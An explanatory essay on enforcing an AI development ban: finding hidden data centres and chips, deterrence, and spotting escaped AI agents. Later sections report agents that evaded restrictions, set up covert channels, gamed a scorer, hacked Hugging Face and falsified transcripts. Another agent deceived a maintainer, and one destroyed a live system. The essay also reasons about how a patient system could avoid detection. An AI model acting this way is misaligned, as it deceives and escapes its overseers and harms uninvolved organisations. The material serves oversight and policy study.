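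The 10,000-chip figure is based on a single open study. Joshua Clymer's image classifier, a narrow AI system, found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

Once analysts have a suspect building, its cooling equipment also helps them estimate what is inside. The research group Epoch AI counts the cooling units and the fans on each one, then uses a model to estimate the building's power use and, from that, its computing capacity, as 404 Media reported in *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Heat is a cruder clue, because a thermal image can show that a building uses a lot of electricity but not what the electricity is for. For example, the thermal-imaging company SatVu released a picture of a hot site in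 Rockdale, Texas, which Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* identifies as a cryptocurrency mine.

Electricity companies can look for customers whose demand stays high and steady day and night. Most offices and shops don't use power this way, but cold stores, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines do. At 10 MW the list of candidates is manageable, because there are probably between 335 and 1,325 data centres that large worldwide. At 0.1 MW a hidden site would sit among millions of ordinary commercial customers. The method also needs the utility's data, which a defecting government can withhold or falsify.

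A government could power a covert project without using the grid. Reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats covert generation on that scale as possible. Gas turbines are easier to obtain but give off exhaust. A NASA satellite has measured nitrogen oxides from the gas plant that powers Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis with about 770,000 AI chips, according to *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026). However, Colossus 2 needs nearly a gigawatt, about a hundred times as much as a site with 10,000 H100s, and the satellite covers only North America.

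All of this is harder when the builders are trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think sites at the upper end would be difficult to hide. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines an extreme case, a cluster of 100,000 chips on the seabed. In most coastal waters, the current would carry away its heat before satellites could detect a warm patch. A listening buoy could pick up the 100 or 120 hertz hum of its transformers, but only from within roughly 5 to 20 kilometres, which usually means entering the suspect country's territorial waters. The hum could also be mistaken for that of ships, wind farms or pumping stations, which has the same pitch.

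The running site might therefore stay completely hidden, but building and repairing it would be conspicuous. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the heavy power cables such a site needs. Training also breaks down often. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and many faults of this kind need someone to unplug or clean a part by hand. Teague and colleagues think a disused mine or an ordinary-looking factory would be a much easier hiding place. Lorries can deliver the equipment, staff can come and go unnoticed, and technicians can reach the machines.

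When a covert site is built matters as much as where it is hidden. A cable laid or a cavern dug before the agreement begins attracts no inspectors, because nobody is looking yet. For later construction, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests comparing buildings with their design documents to look for rooms that shouldn't be there, as nuclear inspectors do. This works only at sites the owner has declared.

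A defector could also divide the work among many small sites. Clark (2025) reported in *Import AI 398* that Google DeepMind had cut the network bandwidth needed for training across distant data centres by a factor of about a hundred. A hundred sites of 1,000 chips would each look unremarkable, but each would also give inspectors another chance to find the project, so dispersal helps the defector only if individual sites are very hard to find. If inspectors had an independent 5% chance of finding each site, they would have a 99% chance of finding at least one. If good concealment cut the chance per site to 0.5%, their chance of finding at least one would drop to 39%.

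### Chips, money and people

New chips are much easier to track than old ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips require, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at a few factories could count every new chip and track it to a monitored building. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work today, and that in the worst case governments could halt production.

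The difficulty is tracking down chips sold before the agreement. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave something like a million unaccounted for, a hundred times the hidden stock in the opening example. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't show where it is, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only about 15% of the total. Governments could find more than Epoch AI did, because it worked from public sources and had no power to demand records.

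American export controls are a real-world test of how well governments can track chips that someone wants to hide. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Nearly 300,000 of these appear in indictments and press investigations. In the largest case, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through a front company. Smaller operators used shell companies and relabelled shipments as tea or toys, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank.

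The total depends heavily on how much smuggling investigators miss. Epoch AI assumes that they detect between 10% and 80% of it, with a middle guess of 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Investigators could detect more under a treaty because the Chinese government, which did not forbid the resale of these chips, would help look for them. But detection would be harder if the smuggler were a state with its own customs service and air force. Epoch AI also points out that catching a repeat offender exposes earlier deals, so investigators can learn of far more shipments than they stop. For a covert project, this might mean that they find the evidence only after the chips have been delivered.

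Banks and financial-intelligence units can look for payments to chip dealers, data-centre suppliers and construction firms. An H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025, so 10,000 would cost roughly $310 million and 1,000 about $31 million. A private group would struggle to hide the larger sum, but a government might not. The OECD's *US Approves $9 Billion for AI Chips Amid National Security Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press reports, describes a secret package to buy chips and infrastructure for American intelligence agencies. Purchases on that scale can pass through classified budgets, though this one soon became public.

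Staff may be a covert project's weakest point. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to advance AI, few enough for governments to track many of them. Agencies could notice when several leave their jobs or stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the United States was working on an atomic bomb because American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission.

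Every employee is also a possible informant. If each of 100 staff has a 1% chance per year of telling an outsider, and they decide independently, the chance that somebody talks is 63% within one year and 95% within three. With only ten staff, those figures drop to 10% and 26%. AI that can do research is so useful to a defector partly because it reduces the number of people who have to keep the secret.

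Scher reviews 28 ways of checking compliance with a research ban and expects whistleblowers and traditional intelligence work to be the most effective against covert projects. He suggests anonymous channels, asylum for informants and their families, and large rewards like those of an American program for reporting financial fraud, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A CIA journal article, *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), also argues that human sources will matter more as AI spreads, because AI will make electronic collection cheap but also flood the world with false information, and a well-placed source can help an agency tell which reports are real.

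### What narrow AI adds

Narrow AI is good at searching a country for unusual buildings, comparing satellite pictures from different months, matching company names across customs records and picking out unusual electricity bills, because analysts can define the target and show the program examples. Software already combines radar images with ships' tracking signals to find vessels that have switched their transponders off, so it could also monitor the cable-laying fleet.

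*AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) addresses a similar problem. Its researchers trained a model made of decision trees to estimate which known data centres were likely to be doing AI work. Public records confirmed some AI sites but could not rule out AI at any other site, so the model had to learn from positive and unlabelled examples. Its ranking placed likely AI centres near the top, but the researchers describe it as a screen, not a way to settle whether a given site is an AI centre.

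Even a good screening program produces mostly false alarms when the target is rare. Suppose 30,000 buildings could hold a cluster and one of them does. A program that catches 99% of real sites and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag about 300 other buildings along with the hidden site. Each flagged building has about a 1 in 300 chance of being the right one. The program is still very useful, because inspectors can visit 300 buildings but not 30,000.

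Narrow tools are worse at interpreting language than images. An analyst might have an intercepted phone call, a warehouse lease, a customs form for "toys" and a résumé with an unexplained gap. Connecting them takes knowledge of business habits, slang, engineering and local politics, often in several languages. General language models are good at this kind of reading. The OECD summary describes American agencies as relying, during a chip shortage, on Anthropic models that the government had officially blacklisted as a security threat.

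A strict narrow-only regime would take general-purpose models away from the people enforcing it. They could still use speech recognition, keyword search and machine translation. Translation would remain available because it can be done with little compute. Google's original 2017 transformer, a translation system, took only about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, far below any proposed limit. Human analysts would have to do the rest of the reading, as they did throughout the Cold War, and would get through much less of it.

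Limiting states to narrow AI would also deprive inspectors at declared companies of a useful tool. Scher thinks the best way to monitor known AI developers is to review their code automatically and monitor how their models are used. Both require software that understands research in some depth. Scher warns that the reviewing AI must resist manipulation and must not try to sabotage the inspection. The MIRI draft avoids most of this loss by letting existing general models run on monitored chips, so its milder ban may be easier to enforce in this respect than one that allows only narrow AI.

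### How sure the defenders could be

Even good clues leave a lot of doubt. Suppose an agency thinks there is a 10% chance that a country has a covert project, or odds of 1 to 9. A satellite then finds cooling towers beside a small warehouse, which is five times more likely if there is a project than if there isn't. Multiplying the odds by five gives 5 to 9, or 36%. Next, an informant reports that several AI researchers have moved to the nearest town. If that is also five times more likely with a project, and the two clues are otherwise unrelated, the odds rise to 25 to 9, or 74%.

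The condition about having no other connection matters. Learning that the warehouse used a lot of electricity would have added little, because almost anything that needs cooling towers does. If, given what the agency already knew, that evidence was only 1.2 times as likely with a project as without one, it would have moved the estimate from 36% to 40%. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the American case that Iraq had mobile germ-weapon laboratories rested largely on one informant's made-up account. A defector could also plant clues at an empty building or in a rival country.

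Whether 74% is enough depends on what the defenders plan to do. Let *b* be the harm that action prevents if the project is real, and *c* the harm it does if there is no project. Acting makes sense when the probability that the project is real is above *c*/(*b* + *c*). An inspection does little harm if the suspicion is wrong. If it prevents twenty times as much harm when the suspicion is right, the threshold is about 5%, so the agency should have asked for one before it had any clues. If a mistaken air strike would do three times as much harm as a justified one would prevent, the threshold is 75%, so 74% is slightly too low.

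The formula is easy to use, but governments would find it hard to agree on *b*, even if they shared all their evidence. A government convinced that the project could kill everyone would set *b* so high that a strike might seem justified at 36%, or even at 10%. A neighbour more worried about nuclear war might refuse at 95%.

When the estimated chance of a covert project is 74%, inspection is the obvious next step, but it could miss a real project. If inspectors would find one 80% of the time, a visit that finds nothing divides the odds by five and brings the estimate back to 36%. Governments may also hesitate to request an inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a right to short-notice inspections that the host cannot refuse, but Scher points out that no member has ever used it.

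### A shrinking target

As algorithms improve, a covert project would move steadily towards the top of the table, where it is hardest to detect. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, training that needed 10²⁶ FLOP would need less than 10²⁴ after about 2.6 years (log 100 ÷ log 6). The project would then need 1,000 chips and some rooftop chillers instead of 100,000 chips and a power station. After about three and a half years, the sixteen chips that anyone may own undeclared under the MIRI draft could do the same training in a year. At a more cautious threefold a year, the drop from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ would take 4.2 years.

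Chips also improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year, so a project able to get new chips would need less power for the same work. Tracking production at the factories should keep the project from getting most of those chips. Algorithms are much harder to confine, because they are ideas that an employee can memorize and take elsewhere.

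A research ban is meant to slow this. Scher guesses informally that criminal penalties, stigma and lost investment would cut worldwide effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. The table shows how long it would then take for 10²⁶ to shrink to 10²⁴, starting from the sixfold rate. The middle column assumes progress is proportional to effort. The right-hand column assumes it is proportional to the square root of effort, since researchers working in parallel often duplicate one another's work.

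| Remaining research effort | Proportional to effort | Square root of effort |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 10% | 26 years | 8 years |
| 1% | 260 years | 26 years |

Even in the less favourable column, the compliant states have much longer to prepare. But these figures describe the whole world's effort, and a covert project by definition ignores the ban. It could also use copies of a 2026 model for research. Scher cites an analysis which found that developers could have produced about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

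A small hidden laboratory could achieve only a limited amount, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and several of the most important advances bring much of their benefit only at large scale. Kaplan, who thinks better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in ability, still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Nobody outside the leading companies knows how far a shortage of chips would hold back a project with plenty of AI systems to do its research. A ban that began before AI could do most of this research would be much more likely to succeed, because anyone who broke it would still need both scarce experts and scarce chips.

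The most optimistic published estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that proposed a US–China agreement called Plan A. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group thinks the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a passage from the group's analysis that gives an 80% range of 0.1% to 1.4% for the share China could divert without leaving unambiguous evidence, if it started a year ahead and the United States enforced the plan competently. According to the post itself, the team had differing intuitions and remains very uncertain.

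Even 1.5% of today's 20.2 million chips is about 300,000, which, working together at the rate assumed above, would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in ten days. Plan A also has a safeguard that a narrow-only regime lacks. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the reasoning, a covert project could not keep pace with the open, inspected projects, which continue to build more capable AI. A narrow-only regime has no such projects, so a defector can pull ahead without moving fast, though it has fewer advances to steal from others.

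### Pressure, sabotage and force

Interdiction means stopping a covert project before it succeeds. The mildest form is pressure, which might begin with a private demand for an inspection and go on to sanctions and a halt to chip sales. Pressure does little harm if the suspicion is wrong, but it alerts the defector, who may then speed up the project or move it.

Sabotage is quicker and easier to deny. In 2025, TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* described a study that found relatively cheap attacks could disable today's leading data centres for months. Those were large, well-known sites in the United States. A covert site would be harder to attack if the attacker knew only roughly where it was, but a government that denies having a data centre cannot easily protest an attack on it.

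In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a theory of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), on the ease of sabotage. If one state makes a bid for superintelligence, its rivals are in danger whether it keeps control of the system or loses it. They therefore have good reason to sabotage the project, with anything from a hidden cyberattack that spoils training to a missile strike on the building. Each state knows this about the others, so none dares to try. To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree in advance on how a confrontation would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see what goes on inside them.

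The RAND analyst Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, restates objections to MAIM that he and two colleagues had made earlier. He argues that the threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Progress comes in many small steps, so there is no obvious moment to attack, and intelligence on a rival's progress would seldom be good enough to justify a war. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could prevent the attack. Each side would also grow more paranoid about the other. Mazarr adds that nuclear deterrence worked because both sides could retaliate after being attacked, whereas MAIM depends on attacking first.

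A ban would weaken some of these objections. The compliant states would be targeting one project or a few, not a rival's whole industry. An undeclared cluster or a training run above the limit would also give them a clearer line to enforce than "too close to superintelligence". But poor intelligence would be a more serious problem, because MAIM was proposed for data centres that rivals can see, and a covert project is designed to stay hidden. The threat of a strike on a nuclear-armed defector would still be hard to believe, even if the target were a single building.

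Mazarr's alternative relies on promises not to attack, better intelligence, continued investment in AI and a society that can absorb damage. Some of this is compatible with a ban, but investment in general AI isn't. He also recommends hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure so that no first strike could destroy it. That would make a verified agreement nearly impossible.

Advocates of a ban think most of this trouble would never arise. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a government that understood the danger would have no motive to cheat, since its own people would die along with everyone else. To deter leaders who did not understand the danger, it says, the great powers should state plainly that they would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their own survival. They could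 then use force as a last resort. The page cites the limited American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent.

According to the page itself, the argument about motive depends on leaders sharing the advocates' estimate of the risk. A ruler who saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of death might well go ahead with a covert project. So might one who planned to stop just short of superintelligence, because that would still be enough to outclass states that had given up general AI. A united and well-armed coalition would deter many such rulers, particularly those without nuclear weapons, if they expected to be caught.

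Iran is an encouraging precedent in some respects. The attackers knew where to aim because Iran's main nuclear sites were large and fixed, and international inspectors had visited them for years. But after the attack, the inspectors could not account for Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium. North Korea, which the advocates also mention, built its bomb despite decades of sanctions and threats.

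Model weights are far easier to move than uranium, because a copy fits on a few portable drives. A strike during construction or training destroys the chips and may set the project back by years. Once the builders have stored a copy of the finished model elsewhere, a strike on the data centre destroys their computing power but not the model.

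## Noticing an AI that has already escaped

A stored copy of a model does nothing until somebody runs it on another computer. Once it is running, searching for a large building is of little use. Defenders have to notice odd activity in a network or a set of accounts, recognise that an AI agent is behind it, and work out whose agent it is.

Suppose an escaped AI makes a hospital's computers fail. If the technicians don't notice an intruder, they restart the machines and don't investigate. If they find one but take it for a criminal gang, the police may seize a server and close the case while copies of the AI keep running elsewhere. If they recognise an AI but can't tell whose it is, their government doesn't know who holds the records of what it did, or which other government to ask for help and which to threaten.

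### What an escaped system leaves behind

An escaped AI needs computing power, and every computer has an owner. If it rents chips from a cloud company, it has to open an account and pay. If it pays with stolen card details, the cardholder may dispute the charge. If it hijacks chips, their owner may get a higher bill or notice other work slowing down. A university with sixteen H100s would soon notice if a rogue AI took them all. A defector who runs the system on hidden chips avoids these traces, but the system still has to connect to other people's networks to attack them.

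An escaped AI may also have to deal with people, who can become suspicious. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. Bhushan (2026) reports in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* that in ten of the runs, agents took 19 unapproved actions on the real internet. One agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, looked up the maintainers of a free software project, invented online identities and pressed one maintainer to accept malicious code. According to Scientific American, when the agent was challenged, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered coming back under another name. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute's general monitoring picked up unusual network traffic.

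Traffic monitors and cautious programmers would still exist if states were limited to narrow AI. But the institute was watching its own test and knew an AI was running in it, whereas most organisations would have no particular reason to suspect one.

An agent that has permission to be in a network is harder to spot. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a US advocacy group, points out that such an agent gets past the defences at the network's edge, has no colleagues who might notice a change in its behaviour, and can gather data and passwords through steps that are each allowed. The group calls it "entirely invisible" to conventional detection, which is slightly overstated, because the network's logs would still record what it did and an investigator with reason to look could find it afterwards.

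### Methods from people who track hackers

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examines how outsiders could find an AI operating beyond human control. It relies on open-source intelligence, which is information anyone can lawfully obtain, and on interviews with 14 practitioners in fields such as computer security, nuclear non-proliferation and human rights investigation.

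Bollinger and colleagues start from threat intelligence, the branch of computer security that studies attackers. Analysts often use the Diamond Model, which describes an intrusion by its attacker, the attacker's abilities, the computers it works from and its victim. Knowing one of these can help analysts find the others. For example, if the same rented server turns up in break-ins at a bank and a university, one attacker may be behind both. Bollinger and colleagues also favour looking for suspicious behaviour over looking for known malicious files, since an AI could write new files for every attack.

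They apply the model to two imagined cases. In one, an agent escapes from the system where it was running and gathers resources for itself. In the other, an institution deliberately installs an agent, which then goes beyond what its operators intended. They think monitors should start with the institutional case because it requires only abilities that AI systems already have. They report that in December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was assigned to fix a routine bug, decided to delete and rebuild the live system, and caused a 13-hour outage.

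The researchers list twelve traces and rate each for how feasible it is to monitor and how much an investigator would learn from it. Six of them appear here.

| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that users publish, showing an AI manipulating or disobeying them | High | High |
| Work far more thorough or sophisticated than its apparent purpose needs | High | High |
| Network traffic to companies that run AI models for customers | Medium | High |
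| Unexpected outside connections, or copies on other machines | Low; high if regulators have access | High |
| Reports in public databases of AI incidents | High | Medium |
| Activity without pauses, at a pace that people can't keep up | Medium | Low, because it is easy to mimic |

The interviewees had most confidence in monitoring network traffic. A strong model needs a lot of hardware, so an agent on a modest computer has to send each step of its reasoning to one of a few large cloud providers. If a hospital's payroll server exchanged messages with such a provider all night, someone should investigate. Narrow software could watch for this using only the addresses and the amount of traffic. However, this method misses any AI that runs on its own chips, including the one in the opening example.

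Narrow software is less suited to spotting the two traces rated high in both columns, because that takes the kind of reading that general models do well.

A strict ban would make an escaped AI easier to notice, a benefit the paper omits. Companies now run huge numbers of lawful agents, and an escaped one can look much like the rest. If the lawful agents disappeared, unexplained agent-like activity would be much more suspicious. Under the MIRI draft, which lets old models keep running, defenders would still have to tell lawful agents from rogue ones, although they could check whether an agent's requests went to a declared data centre.

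All the ratings are expert judgements. When Bollinger and colleagues published in June 2026, they had no confirmed escape to test their methods on, and they give no figures for how often each trace would be missed or raise a false alarm. They accept that no one can detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence from public information alone. Much of the best evidence is in private records at AI companies and cloud providers.

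### OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face

Less than three weeks after the paper appeared, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call the break-in the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved organisation's systems from start to finish on their own (*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*).

The trouble had begun two months earlier, in May, when agents in training discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. OpenAI had not intended them to communicate. By 26 May some had used the store to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team noticed both an agent using the messages and cases of forbidden internet access.

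On 27 June a cybersecurity monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to an evaluation of hacking skills and saw that the agents were using the store as a message board, but the people on call advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On 4 July the agents' heavy use brought the store down, and investigators then found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The investigators took the store offline, closed the weaknesses they knew about and allowed evaluations to resume on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had not yet understood the significance of the messages.

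Agents got back onto the internet on 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, a Thursday, and said it had detected the intruder earlier that week, so it took between two and five days to notice. By then the company knew that an autonomous AI system was responsible, but not which model it used or who had built it.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data, unaware that its agents were the intruders. A second alarm on 19 July, about odd requests involving accounts on OpenAI's own systems, led its staff to files that the agents had stored with an outside service. On 20 July they found Hugging Face passwords in the files and warned the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those passwords after the break-in, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI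 server and the same outside storage account.

| Earlier event | Time until OpenAI made the connection on 20 July |
|---|---|
| Internal team sees forbidden internet access, around 26 May | About 55 days |
| Staff trace an alarm to the evaluation, 27 June | 23 days |
| Agents regain internet access, 8 July | 12 days |
| Break-in at Hugging Face begins, 11 July | 9 days |
| Hugging Face announces the break-in, 16 July | 4 days |

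The largest gaps came after people had noticed something. In late May and again in June, OpenAI's staff had evidence that the agents were evading their restrictions, and they knew whose agents they were. A rule requiring staff to stop the test when they found such evidence would have helped more than a better detector. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI's staff will now get an alert within 30 minutes of a problem, and that work will pause automatically if nobody resolves it. In *Out of Bounds*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Mehta (2026) sees deep flaws in both AI companies' security practices and the way governments regulate those companies.

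### Whether the detectors were narrow

Hugging Face relied on general AI to detect and investigate a break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that language models sorted the company's security alerts, and that connections between those alerts revealed the break-in. Staff then used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder, reconstruct what had happened, and separate real damage from decoys. This analysis took hours, and the company estimates that it would usually take days.

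They first tried leading commercial models, but the safeguards blocked real attack code because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. They switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese general model with open weights, and ran it on the company's own computers. A strict narrow-only regime would forbid GLM-5.2 if it exceeded the permitted level. The MIRI draft would probably allow it, though only on monitored chips if the cluster was large.

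Without these models, people could still have done Hugging Face's analysis, but more slowly. At one minute per action, reading 17,000 actions takes 283 hours, or a working week for seven analysts. Analysts could manage that for one break-in, but not for a thousand at once. It is less clear whether narrow tools would have noticed the intruder. Ordinary software can flag an unusual login or a strange connection, but Hugging Face attributes the detection to links between several weak signals, and separate narrow tools are weakest at combining findings.

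OpenAI describes its alarm only as a cybersecurity monitoring tool. Both alerts concerned technical activity that software without general AI can detect. Two companies made the final identification by comparing passwords, a server name and a storage account, which anyone could have done with a spreadsheet once they knew to compare the lists. Narrow software searching a shared database of such clues might have found the match several days earlier, if both companies had been willing to contribute to it.

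### What a quieter system would change

Three outside investigators examined the agents' behaviour for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. According to the resulting report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the main message board during the attack period and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, and they were trying to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

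Such a sophisticated operation, carried out for a test score, closely fits the mismatch between effort and purpose that Bollinger and colleagues list. Hugging Face could see only the effort, and the purpose became clear when OpenAI opened its records.

Those records were slightly unreliable. Agents had studied how to alter their own transcripts because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read them, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it checked. A system trying to deceive investigators would have a stronger reason to falsify its transcripts. METR's team had six days on site and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so it delegated much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. METR's remit excluded OpenAI's own detection and response, so the account of who noticed what inside the company comes from OpenAI alone.

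The agents made some effort at disguise, but they don't seem to have put secrecy first. The blogger skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or one every 22 seconds. Suppose each action independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of raising an alarm that somebody follows up. The defenders would then have about an 83% chance of catching the intruder (1 − 0.9999¹⁷⁶⁰⁰). If a more patient system needed only 500 actions, their chance would fall to about 5%.

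Acting slowly has drawbacks for the attacker. If the quiet system also spread its 500 actions over six months, the defenders would have that long to repair weaknesses, change passwords and receive tips from elsewhere. The system would also have to keep its computers running and pay its bills throughout. An attacker that moves faster is easier to notice, unless it can make each action much less conspicuous. Nobody can measure how inconspicuous a superintelligent attacker could make its actions.

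The July agents were also still running on OpenAI's computers, where the company could read their reasoning and stop its own evaluations. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes full escape from breaking out of a restricted environment and breaking into someone else's. The latter two have happened, but full escape remains hypothetical. After a full escape, no company would have a complete record of what the system was doing, and the owner of the original might not know that a copy existed.

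The case shows that a victim can detect a fast, noisy group of agents from 2026 within days and recognise them as AI without their builder's help. It provides little evidence about whether anyone would notice a system that limits its activity, runs on a defector's chips and has human accomplices who can answer awkward questions.

### An attack with several possible authors

OpenAI disclosed its role a day after discovering it, but a government might have to decide what to do long before anyone admits responsibility. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at the research organisation RAND that put participants in this position. They played the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. In the scenario, called Robot Insurgency, rogue AI agents had launched a worldwide cyberattack,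 but the participants had to consider who was responsible. They discussed what the attack meant for national security, compared possible responses and recommended one to the president. RAND ran the scenario four times.

Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. If China had ordered the attack, the United States might threaten retaliation and keep its evidence secret. If the AI had escaped human control, the United States would need Chinese officials to search their own data centres and share what they found. Threatening China by mistake could make that cooperation impossible, but waiting for certainty also does harm if power stations are failing.

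Many participants thought that current capabilities would be inadequate. Some felt that if a rogue AI really was responsible, an effective response might be almost impossible, because in the scenario it had already spread so widely. They wanted faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, infrastructure better able to withstand damage, and a detailed plan drawn up before the crisis. Four runs of one scenario can't show how a real government would behave, and participants were pessimistic partly because the scenario began after the AI had spread. But the disagreement over blame would arise even if the attack were small enough to stop.

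A ban could make attribution harder by discouraging confession. OpenAI faced embarrassment and legal trouble when it came forward, but running the agents had not itself been a crime. A defector whose system escaped could not warn anyone without admitting to breaking the agreement. Governments could reduce this problem by promising lighter penalties to anyone who reported an escape at once, as competition authorities do for the first member of a price-fixing cartel to come forward. The promise would have to be generous, since the defector might fear a military strike more than a fine.

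### Reporting an incident in time

In October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidance that addresses several of the July failures. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The agencies use "super intelligence" to mean today's most advanced AI, a much lower bar than the superintelligent adversary defined earlier.

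Developers should write down in advance which signs count as an incident or a near miss and how severe each one is. With such criteria, the staff on call on 27 June would not have had to decide for themselves whether an improvised message board mattered. The agencies also want developers to watch any route by which an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model unobserved, protect the monitors from tampering, and set up a channel through which outsiders can report harm. Hugging Face could have used such a channel to send OpenAI the server name it had found. Later steps include coordinating with the victims, notifying the government and informing the public.

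Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, describes the agencies' recommendations as the most detailed federal guidance so far on securing the environments in which companies test AI. They are written mainly for organisations that train or evaluate powerful agents. Victims have less guidance, and Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that this leaves them dangerously exposed. CISA has since issued separate advice for government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, describes it as a call for quicker action against AI-driven break-ins.

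The October guidance also defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions without instructions from its operator or an adversary. This definition covers an accident like the one in July but not a rogue AI acting on a defector's orders, which an ordinary cybersecurity team would have to handle as a hostile attack. The team may be unable to tell the two apart during the first days, so separate procedures for accidents and attacks could delay the response if each office waits for the other to take charge.

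Writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that AI companies moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer's escapes, but the ability to detect loss of control has fallen behind what AI can do. The July record partly supports this, although on 27 June OpenAI's monitoring worked and the failure was in the human decision that followed. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* also identifies that problem, noting that companies have no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

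RAND adds that detection depends largely on developers testing and monitoring their own models, with little outside checking. A covert project would not report to anyone, so the first warning would probably have to come from a victim, a cloud provider or an informant. Compliant states would need a single office to receive these warnings, staffed at weekends and authorized to compare evidence from companies and countries that don't normally share it.

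## Protecting computers and institutions from attack

Once a warning arrives, much depends on how hard the threatened computers are to break into. Attackers usually get in through a software flaw, a stolen password or an employee who falls for a trick. Defenders can repair flaws as they find them, but this works only if they find them before the attacker does. They can also build a few critical systems so that an attacker gains little from being cleverer than the defenders.

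### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

Repairing software takes four steps. Somebody finds the flaw, writes a fix, tests it and installs it on every computer that runs the program.

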